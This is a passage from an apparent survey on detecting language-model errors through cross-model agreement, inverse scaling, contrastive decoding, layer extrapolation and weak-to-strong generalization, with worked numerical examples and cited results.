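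The idea came from comparing two models. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is encouraging, because on about nine in ten of those questions, at least one of Llama's answers differed from Qwen's. But an error counted as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample, so the 9.6% leaves out any question where Llama made Qwen's mistake in all but one. Llama was also five times larger and came from another company, so the figure doesn't show which difference helped.

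One small comparison suggests that the second model's size mattered more than its family. On science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's own probe detected the model's self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 for Qwen and 0.845 for Llama. Adding one with about 70 billion raised it to 0.869 and 0.879, respectively. So a much larger model from the same family helped detect many errors that the smaller one repeated every time.

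### When the larger model is the one that is wrong

Researchers had already found questions on which larger models do worse. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one with a sixtieth of its parameters.

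Lin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two sources of error. GPT-3 got 1,241 × 123 wrong because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough, and a larger model should learn it better. But if a false answer is common in the training text, learning that text better makes a model more likely to repeat the answer. They call such answers imitative falsehoods. When they asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the second largest model's answer was that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

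There are two reasons to doubt the trend. Lin and colleagues counted evasive answers as truthful, so small models could score well by saying little. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion wasn't possible. Lin and colleagues also dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for that model. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, and it wasn't used to choose the questions. On similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, larger models did better, so imitation seems to be at least part of the explanation.

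The four GPT-3 models all gave different answers about the mirror. Someone comparing them would have noticed that the answer changed with size, but would have chosen the superstition if they trusted the largest model. If a misconception is common enough for even the small models to learn it, models of every size will repeat it, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

More cases of inverse scaling came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe 11 winning tasks from 99 submissions, nearly all of them easy for people. They attribute the failures to four causes:

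- **Strong memory of the training text.** When told to repeat a sentence that contains a typo, larger models more often correct it.
- **Imitation of bad patterns.** Larger models repeat common mistakes in logic, such as failing to conclude that P is false when Q is false and P would imply Q.
- **An easier task inside the real one.** When someone inserts "not" into a question, larger models more often answer the original question.
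- **Misleading examples.** If the example bets in a prompt all turn out as their odds suggest, larger models learn to judge a bet by its outcome rather than its odds.

Most of these trends appeared in models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Agreement between two large models on such a task is therefore poor evidence that their answer is correct, even if they come from different companies. Small models aren't always a useful check either, because their accuracy on some of the tasks was close to chance. On a question with two options, a random guess matches the larger model's wrong answer half the time.

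### Trends that reverse

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) tested the contest's 11 tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, the largest with about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, accuracy fell with size and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout.

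Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model guesses because it can do neither the real task nor the easier one hidden inside it. A medium-sized model does the easier task instead and gets the wrong answer, while a large model can recognize the real task. They call this hypothesis speculative and didn't test it directly, but it fits their finding that one worked example in the prompt turned the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat trends.

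Models whose performance recovered still couldn't always do the task. On several tasks, the largest PaLM was no better than the smallest, and on the negated questions the best model was close to guessing. McKenzie and colleagues add that performance can improve with size and then decline, as it did on a task where models had to ignore an instruction hidden in the text they were processing.

These reversals limit what agreement across sizes can show. Suppose that a 1-billion-parameter model guesses right, models with 8 and 62 billion parameters give the same wrong answer because of a distractor, and one with 540 billion gets the answer right. On a task that hasn't yet reversed, the largest model would be wrong too. The agreement looks the same in both cases, and predicting whether the next size up would break it requires extrapolation.

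Much of the discussion of inverse scaling still relies on these early tasks. In 2025, Gema and colleagues cited TruthfulQA and the contest as evidence that falsehoods may become more common as models grow, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the contest's betting task to illustrate the problem. Recent studies find that inverse scaling occurs in a minority of cases on ordinary benchmarks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared pairs of models that take both images and text. The larger model did clearly worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, and the rate ranged from about 1% to 14% across benchmarks.

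*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 language models on 1,485 standard problems. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better than those with 10 billion or fewer on 715 problems and worse on 115. On those 115, the small models led by an average of 28 percentage points. Some of these leads must be due to chance, because Hakim selected the problems by their results.

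Asking for short answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26 points, and Hakim concludes from this that wordiness had caused the errors. That may be partly right, but the large models had done badly on these problems with the original prompt, so almost any change of prompt would probably have helped. The improvement does show that many of the errors weren't stable, since the large models could often find the right answer with a different prompt.

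### Agreement during training

A single training run also produces a series of weaker and stronger models. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) tried using agreement between them as a sign of confidence. They saved five versions, called checkpoints, while training a model that answered questions by picking out words from Wikipedia passages. If enough checkpoints gave the final answer, they assigned it 100% confidence, and otherwise 0%.

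On one question, more training made the answer worse. Asked who sang "You'll Be a Woman Soon" in the film *Pulp Fiction*, the model correctly named the band Urge Overkill early in training. By the end, it had switched to Neil Diamond, the original singer, with 93% confidence. The method assigned 0% confidence because the earlier checkpoints disagreed with the final answer.

Si and colleagues scored the method by averaging two errors, how far confidence fell below 100% on right answers and how far it rose above 0% on wrong ones, so lower scores are better. Checkpoint agreement scored 31.7, compared with 42.5 for temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust a model's confidence. Agreement among five separately trained models scored 32.2, so most of the benefit came from comparing several models rather than from following one through training. On a different set of questions, checkpoints had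 a somewhat larger advantage over separately trained models, scoring 39.0 to their 41.0.

This is mainly of historical interest, because the models were far smaller than today's and could only copy answers from a passage. Most users of commercial models also have no access to their checkpoints.

### Partly stable errors

Tan and colleagues count an error as stable only if every sample repeats it, but many errors are partly stable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into bias and variance. They ran each question at least 30 times, changing the random draw and, on multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, the scatter between runs:

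$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model that scores 0 makes the same mistake on every run, while a model that scores 1 has a correct average prediction, and all of its error comes from variation between runs.

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size by testing Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors were also more systematic. On the hardest, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose, because variance fell much more slowly with size than on easy questions. The researchers caution that the trend for the hardest questions is noisy.

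This may explain why the self-consistent errors persisted, since short questions about science and trivia resemble the easy group. Resampling a larger model would catch a smaller share of its errors on such questions, but on questions that need long reasoning, resampling may catch at least as large a share as it does with a smaller model.

Longer reasoning also went with more variable errors, both in Qwen3 and in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Question difficulty explains part of this, but the pattern held within individual questions. When the researchers split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more variable but about as accurate.

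This result and Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often can both hold, because the two measures differ. If four of eight samples are right and the other four give the same wrong answer, variance is high because the samples are split between two answers, but the wrong answers all match. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter chains. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget instead, errors became slightly less variable for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

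Averaging up to 32 samples from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of samples and didn't change bias, as the theory predicts.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, it will usually fail inconsistently rather than steadily pursue a wrong goal. But they measured bias only on tasks with clearly defined right answers. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink.

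In a long answer, an error can persist after the model has made it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long answers from several model families. In one test, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters made unsupported claims 63% of the time at the start of an answer and about 72% by the end, a relative increase of 14%. For a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the rate rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. Despite the paper's title, the larger model was still far more reliable at the end of the answer.

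But its later errors were harder to notice. For Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a series. Once a false claim is part of the text, every new sample of the next claim builds on it, so the samples agree more.

### Which errors growth removes

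Growth is good at removing errors that come from not having learned something well enough. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the 8,913 references they got for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the number of parameters in billions, $P$, and the number of scholarly works on the topic, $S$:

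$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the most and least common topics in the study, the formula gives:

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

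The larger model scores higher on both topics, but its score on the rare topic is only slightly above the small model's score on climate change. Size and frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores, so individual results can differ considerably from the formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the printed formula gives about 33 trillion.

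Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, which is a conflict of interest. However, the other four researchers tested the service against human judgments and found 94% agreement. The study covers only references, which models may see more often in training than other kinds of facts. It also didn't measure whether models of different sizes invent the same references.

Larger models also resist some kinds of misleading text better and others worse. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a short text before a factual question and measured how much the text raised the model's raw score for a wrong word. The text was either a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich," or a random word, such as "Calculator."

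As models grew from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at copying from the prompt and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they have learned. A random word doesn't conflict with anything, so only the improvement in copying affects its boost.

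Even in the largest model, the false statement had the stronger effect. A boost of 1.97 multiplies a word's odds relative to an unaffected word by about seven, which is rarely enough to make the model answer a question about capitals with "Calculator". A second model family showed the same pattern, but the study included no model above 13 billion parameters.

A programming request can rest on a plausible false premise that nothing the model has learned contradicts. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, 270 requests that nobody could fulfill. Some were mathematically impossible, and others mentioned a software package or feature that sounded real but didn't exist. The right response was usually to point out the problem. The table shows how often models instead wrote code or made claims with no basis in reality.

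| Type of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent package or feature | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

The larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, which textbooks discuss, but only slightly better at recognizing a made-up JavaScript or Rust package. Training text can't list every unused name. The models in the three groups differ in age and training, so size may not explain all the improvement. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, the closest comparison, both failed on 46% of all requests.

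The models also tended to fail on the same requests. At least 16 of the 17 models failed on 33 requests, and all 17 failed on 11 of those. If each model had failed on a random 54% of requests, the average rate, we would expect fewer than one request on which 16 or more failed. One of the 33 was a question about how to use a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, responded with an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real, although a search of the public package registry would have shown that it didn't exist.

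## Can the direction of change across sizes point to the right answer?

Comparisons of a small model with a large one usually check whether both give the same answer, but not how far that answer leads the alternatives in each model. If a wrong answer has a wide lead in the small model and a narrow one in the large model, the two agree, but a still larger model might give a different answer. The direction of change could therefore reveal some errors that checking for agreement would miss.

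### Subtracting a small model from a large one

The idea comes from a method for generating better text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, noticed that the typical failures of large models, such as repetition, are even more common in small ones. They therefore scored each possible next token by subtracting the small model's log-probability from the large model's:

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(x) - \log p_{\text{small}}(x)$$

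In one example, the large model gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, and ranked "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which were already in the text, above it. Subtracting the small model's scores put "1961" ahead of both, because the small model gave it a much lower probability than the large model did.

Subtraction alone would produce nonsense. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was almost zero, and worse continuations scored higher. In the Hawaii example, the highest difference went to a meaningless token, "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's was tens of thousands of times lower. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens that were at least a tenth as probable as the top token under the large model. When the large model gives one token nearly all the probability,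 only that token passes the filter, so subtraction can't change the choice.

### A forecast of a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, showed that subtraction can also be read as a forecast. They work with the models' raw scores, $L$:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = L_{\text{large}} - \frac{1}{T}L_{\text{small}}$$

A higher $T$ gives the small model less influence. The theorem assumes that $T$ is above 1 and that each token's score changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. If $s$ stands for size, the contrastive score then equals $1-\frac{1}{T}$ times the score of a hypothetical larger model with size

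$$s_{\text{hyp}} = \left(\frac{s_{\text{large}}^{\,T}}{s_{\text{small}}}\right)^{\frac{1}{T-1}}$$

The proof extends a straight line. Between the two real models, a token's score changes by $L_{\text{large}} - L_{\text{small}}$. Continuing the line for a further $\frac{1}{T-1}$ of that distance gives

$$L_{\text{hyp}} = L_{\text{large}} + \frac{L_{\text{large}} - L_{\text{small}}}{T-1}$$

Multiplying this by $1-\frac{1}{T}$ gives the contrastive score. Every token's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

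Suppose $T$ is 2, and the two models have 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The large model is about 99 times the size of the small one, so the hypothetical model is about 99 times the size of the large one, with about 680 billion parameters. The table gives invented scores for two answers.

| | 70 million | 6.9 billion | Extrapolated to 680 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of answer A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
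| Score of answer B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of B, if A and B are the only options | 95% | 73% | 27% |

B leads in both real models, so anyone checking for agreement would accept it. The extrapolation picks A.

The method can thus count against an answer that stays the same at both sizes, but it doesn't always, because only the answer's lead matters (adding 10 to all of a model's scores wouldn't change its probabilities). B's lead shrinks from 3 to 1, so the forecast puts it at −1. If the lead had stayed at 3, B would still win. When $T$ is 1, however, subtraction cancels any lead that the two models share. Chang and colleagues show this with the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden". The small model could predict each next word, so contrastive decoding gave the right words probabilities near zero.

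### When the obvious answer is right

B's lead may also shrink because the large model gives weight to a wider range of acceptable answers. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question whose clues point to bees. Both models give the most weight to "bees", but only the large one also gives much weight to "invertebrates". Extrapolation therefore ranks "invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly. Chang and colleagues call this tendency "obvious blindness".

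We can't tell from the table's scores for two model sizes whether extrapolation will correct an error or introduce one. It corrects an error that both models share if B is "the same" and A is "4% lower" in the reservoir question, but with the same scores it introduces an error if B is "bees" and A is "invertebrates".

The result also depends on $T$. In the table's example, A overtakes B only if $T$ is below 3, which corresponds to a hypothetical model of more than about 70 billion parameters. The best $T$ differs between tasks, and researchers usually find it by checking results against known answers, so the method usually still needs some labeled data.

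O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much this setting matters when subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model from LLaMA-65B on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They use a different number for the strength of subtraction, but it converts directly to $T$, from which the theorem gives the hypothetical size.

| $T$ | Hypothetical size | Accuracy on GSM8K |
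|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 65 billion (the real model) | 51.0% |
| 5 | about 170 billion | 57.7% |
| 3 | about 430 billion | 56.8% |
| 2 | about 2.8 trillion | 44.6% |

A moderate extrapolation helped, but a longer one did worse than the large model alone.

Another of their results casts doubt on the assumption that scores are linear in log size. If they were, a 7-billion-parameter model would lie on the same line as the 1.5-billion one, and subtracting either model's scores would point the same way. With the 7-billion model and a $T$ of 3, the hypothetical model has about 200 billion parameters, close to the 170 billion in the table. Yet accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 57.7% for the 1.5-billion model. Part of the gap may be noise, since a line's slope is harder to estimate from two points that are close together. But when O'Brien and Lewis used a version of the 7-billion model from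 early in its training, accuracy rose to 57.0%.

This suggests that the difference in skill matters more than the difference in size. *LightReasoner* (2025) supports this with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them specialized in mathematics. Training the specialist on the contrast between them raised its accuracy by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

Subtraction did not help on every task. It lowered accuracy by about two points on two tests of factual recall and made no real difference on the harder MATH problems, of which LLaMA-65B solved only about 10%. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that subtraction can't help with tasks well beyond the large model's ability, which would make the trend across sizes least useful on the hardest questions.

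### Fitting a curve over several sizes

Chang and colleagues propose a remedy for obvious blindness, called asymptotic probability decoding. It uses the sizes in between and fits a curve that levels off. If a token's probability is falling, the curve is

$$p(s) = p_\infty + a\,e^{-b(s-d)}$$

where $s$ is now the logarithm of model size, $a$, $b$ and $d$ set the curve's shape, and $p_\infty$ is the predicted probability for an infinitely large model. For a rising probability, the method fits the same curve to $1-p$.

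The sizes in between can separate the two stories about B. Suppose there are four models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

| Probability of B | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores follow a straight line | 95% | 91% | 84% | 73% | 27% at 680 billion |
| Probability levels off | 95% | 80% | 75% | 73% | 72% in the limit |

The figures for the smallest and largest models are the same in both rows, but B's lead is shrinking quickly in the first row and has almost stopped shrinking in the second.

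Running every size for every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues retrained the smallest model on a million lines of Wikipedia so that subtracting its output from the largest model's would give roughly the limit of the fitted curve. After that, only those two models have to be run. They tested the method on three families that are now old and small: Pythia (seven sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters), OPT (five sizes up to 6.7 billion) and Qwen1.5 (three sizes up to 4 billion).

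The table shows accuracy for Pythia on commonsense and science questions.

| Benchmark | 6.9 billion alone | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic probability decoding | 12 billion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| QASC, with relevant facts | 85.6% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| QASC, question only | 62.1% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| ARC | 69.2% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 71.9% |
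| SocialIQA | 66.2% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The curve did better than plain subtraction when the prompt included facts that made the QASC questions easier, but not without them. This fits the idea that subtraction mainly harms obvious answers. The differences are small, though, and each test had only about 900 to 1,100 questions. The researchers also chose the best $T$ using the same questions, and left out those where the right answer wasn't among the 6.9-billion-parameter model's top 20 tokens.

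On writing tasks, the clearest gain was for OPT. The share of names in its text that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 38.2% with contrastive decoding to 34.1%, while the text stayed about as varied. For Pythia, the share fell only from 42.2% to 41.1%.

The other two families gave mixed results on the question benchmarks. Qwen1.5 gained little except on SocialIQA. With OPT, plain subtraction beat the curve on CommonsenseQA, 70.7% to 69.5%, and both beat the real 13-billion-parameter OPT model, which scored 66.0%. That model did slightly worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter one, perhaps because they were trained differently. So extrapolation can improve accuracy without correctly predicting how the next model in the family will behave.

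For someone with a single unchecked answer, the most relevant test is one done without the retraining. Chang and colleagues ran all seven Pythia sizes on each question and fitted the curves directly. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 66.0%, compared with 65.8% for the largest model alone, and no benchmark in the table improved by more than a point. The researchers suspect the probabilities are too noisy to fit a reliable curve to each token. Retraining on a million lines of text may average out some of that noise, but a person looking at one question can't do this.

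Researchers still use contrastive decoding with newer models. For example, *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) pairs versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, but its experiments are about speed. Nobody appears to have published a test of the curve-fitting method on large recent models.

### Smooth averages and sudden steps

More recent evidence suggests that the error on a single token rarely follows a straight line as models grow. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted individual tokens. For a typical token, the error stayed level, dropped over a narrow range of sizes, and then leveled off. The average error over all tokens still fell smoothly, because the drops happened at different sizes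 for different tokens.

This may be why straight lines work for averages. In the study of scholarly references, Smith and colleagues found that scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size within each of four model families, with three to six models per family. A smooth average doesn't justify extending the line for a single question. If both models are too small to have learned the answer, there is no trend to extend. If only one has learned it, the line predicts further change that won't happen. This error is harmless when the right answer is rising, but it can also put a wrong answer ahead of the right one, such as "invertebrates" ahead of "bees".

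There is better evidence that a trend's direction carries over to other sizes. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) generated text to which an OPT model with 125 million parameters assigned a high probability and one with 30 billion assigned a low probability. The texts were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Larger OPT models assigned these texts lower probabilities, even at sizes not used to produce them. The same pattern appeared in GPT-Neo, a separate model family. However, this method deliberately picks texts for which the two models' probabilities differ greatly, and the difference will be smaller for most competing answers.

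In the same study, larger models assigned higher probability to both the correct and the incorrect options on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy improved because the correct options eventually became more probable than the incorrect ones. The trend in an answer's probability is therefore informative only when compared with the trends for competing answers.

### Extrapolating across the layers of one model

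Someone with only one model can look for a trend inside it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can apply its final step to an earlier layer's output to see which token it would predict at that point. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's score over the later layers and extends it. If "Olympia" is gaining on "Seattle" in the last layers of a 32-layer model, it might overtake "Seattle" at an imaginary 33rd.

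They also tested a filter that only removes unlikely tokens, without any extrapolation. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the filter achieves alone:

| Benchmark | Model alone | Filter only | Filter and extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 64.0% | 66.0% | 72.1% |
| GSM8K | 42.8% | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| TriviaQA | 50.0% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |

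On the last two, which test factual recall, the filter produced the whole gain. Extrapolation added some gain on the reasoning tasks, but the model took about five times as long per token. A straight line fit the scores well only near the top layers.

Studies of models that describe images raise similar doubts. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes nearly all the benefit of contrastive decoding in these models to the filter. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that replacing the contrast with random noise gave better scores. These methods usually contrast a clear image with a distorted one, so these results are weak evidence about model size. In O'Brien and Lewis's text experiments, the filter alone didn't improve a vote among many samples, but full contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of a 20-sample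 vote on GSM8K from 68% to 74%.

Extrapolation across layers also works only for some tokens. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended a token's trend only if its probability had risen or fallen steadily over the last layers. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, their full method scored 36.1% with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, compared with 32.7% without extrapolation and 30.5% when they extrapolated every leading token. Extrapolating about five layers past the last one worked best on average, and accuracy dropped quickly beyond a certain point.

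A trend across layers is also weaker evidence than one across sizes. Layers are successive steps in a single model's computation, so the trend shows which answer that model is moving toward rather than which answer a better model would give. If the model has learned a misconception, the probability of the mistaken answer may well keep rising through the last layer.

### When the trend points the wrong way

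Extrapolation predicts the answer a larger model would give, which may be wrong. If a misconception grows with size, as GPT-3's superstition about the smashed mirror does, extrapolation would therefore favor it even more strongly. On tasks with U-shaped scaling, comparing two models below the turning point would show a trend toward the wrong answer, with no sign that the trend would reverse at larger sizes.

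The trend can also reflect differences other than size, such as training data, because contrastive decoding amplifies any difference between two models. Chang and colleagues imagine a small model that mentions Biden more often relative to Trump than the large one does. Subtracting the small model's scores then favors Trump, and could produce the false statement that Trump was president from 2020 to 2024. They therefore recommend using models from one family, trained on the same data for a similar time.

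Even models from one family may differ in the training that turns them into assistants. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model before and after this training to isolate what it learned about following instructions. Someone comparing a small and a large chatbot from the same company usually can't tell how much of the difference between their answers comes from size and how much from this training.

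## What does a strong model's disagreement with a weak teacher reveal?

Extrapolation compares a small model with a large one without changing either. Researchers can also train the large model to copy the small one's answers, then look at which answers it fails to copy. Because this training rewards every match, any remaining disagreement may come from something the large model had already learned.

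### The weak-to-strong experiment

The founding experiment comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could train an AI that is better than they are at the task in question. They used a weak model in place of the person and followed three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on one task) using correct answers. This model is the teacher.
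2. The teacher answered new questions, and they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

If the student only imitated the teacher, the two would be equally accurate. When the student does better, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

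$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right on 60% of questions, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A student only as accurate as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training computation of the smallest. Nearly all students beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

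- **Language tasks.** On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students.
- **Chess puzzles.** The PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap.
- **Reward modeling.** Here the model predicts which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

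Later results on the size gap between teacher and student are also mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models were closer in size, but also when the student was larger.

The PGR can make a teacher look more useful than it was, because it ignores what the student could do before training. In the chess experiment, some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides a newer example. Its teacher, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on the teacher's answers and 87.0% after training on correct ones. The student's PGR would be 97% after training on the teacher's answers, but it would already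 have been 78% before any training.

Still, a teacher that was right about half the time raised the student's accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points. Burns and colleagues explain such gains by saying that the student already has the relevant abilities from its original training, so the teacher only has to make clear what the task is.

### Which mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which student and teacher give the same answer. This agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of the shared answers are wrong.

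The student might have made some of those mistakes without the teacher, but the change in its accuracy during training suggests that it copied many of them. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, although finding that peak requires knowing the correct answers.

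On all three kinds of task, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The following invented numbers show what this trend implies for 100 yes-or-no questions when the teacher is right on 70.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the teacher, both right | 67 | 67 |
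| Agrees with the teacher, both wrong | 22 | 15 |
| Disagrees and is right | 8 | 15 |
| Disagrees and is wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Student's accuracy | 75% | 82% |
| Agreement with the teacher | 89% | 82% |

On yes-or-no questions, the student's lead over the teacher equals its correct disagreements minus its wrong ones. For the larger student, that is 15 − 3 = 12 points. So if a student beats its teacher on these questions, most of its disagreements are correct. Confirming that a student is ahead requires an answer key, but nearly all of Burns and colleagues' students beat their teachers, so it is reasonable to guess the same for similar tasks.

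Agreement is much less informative here. The larger student is right 82% of the time overall, and also 82% of the time when it agrees with the teacher (67 of 82 answers). Two independent models with accuracies of 70% and 82% would be right on 91% of the answers they agreed on. Training the student on the teacher's answers made it agree with the teacher's wrong answers as well as the right ones.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data. For example, the small model might rely on a crude cue and confuse cases that the large model can distinguish. So if the large model is trained on the small model's answers but doesn't reproduce a mistake, that mistake was probably due to the small model's limitations.

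But the surviving answers can still be wrong. The larger student in the table still shares 15 mistakes with its teacher. The two may have learned the same misconception from their training text, the question may be too hard for both models, or the mistake may follow such a simple pattern that the student learned it from the teacher's answers.

### The confidence loss

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the student was trained to match. Their confidence loss mixes the teacher's answer with the student's own current answer. If $p_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's probability for "yes", and $\hat{y}_{\text{student}}$ is 1 if the student currently favors "yes" and 0 if it favors "no", the new target is

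$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\hat{y}_{\text{student}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0, so that the student first learns the task from the teacher, and rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student gives it 30%. Ordinary training would push the student up toward 80%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student down toward 20%. If the correct answer is "no", this helps the student keep its right answer despite the teacher's error. But if the correct answer is "yes", the student becomes more confident in its mistake even though the teacher was right.

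The method therefore helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was smaller. It also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models do worse even when trained on correct answers.

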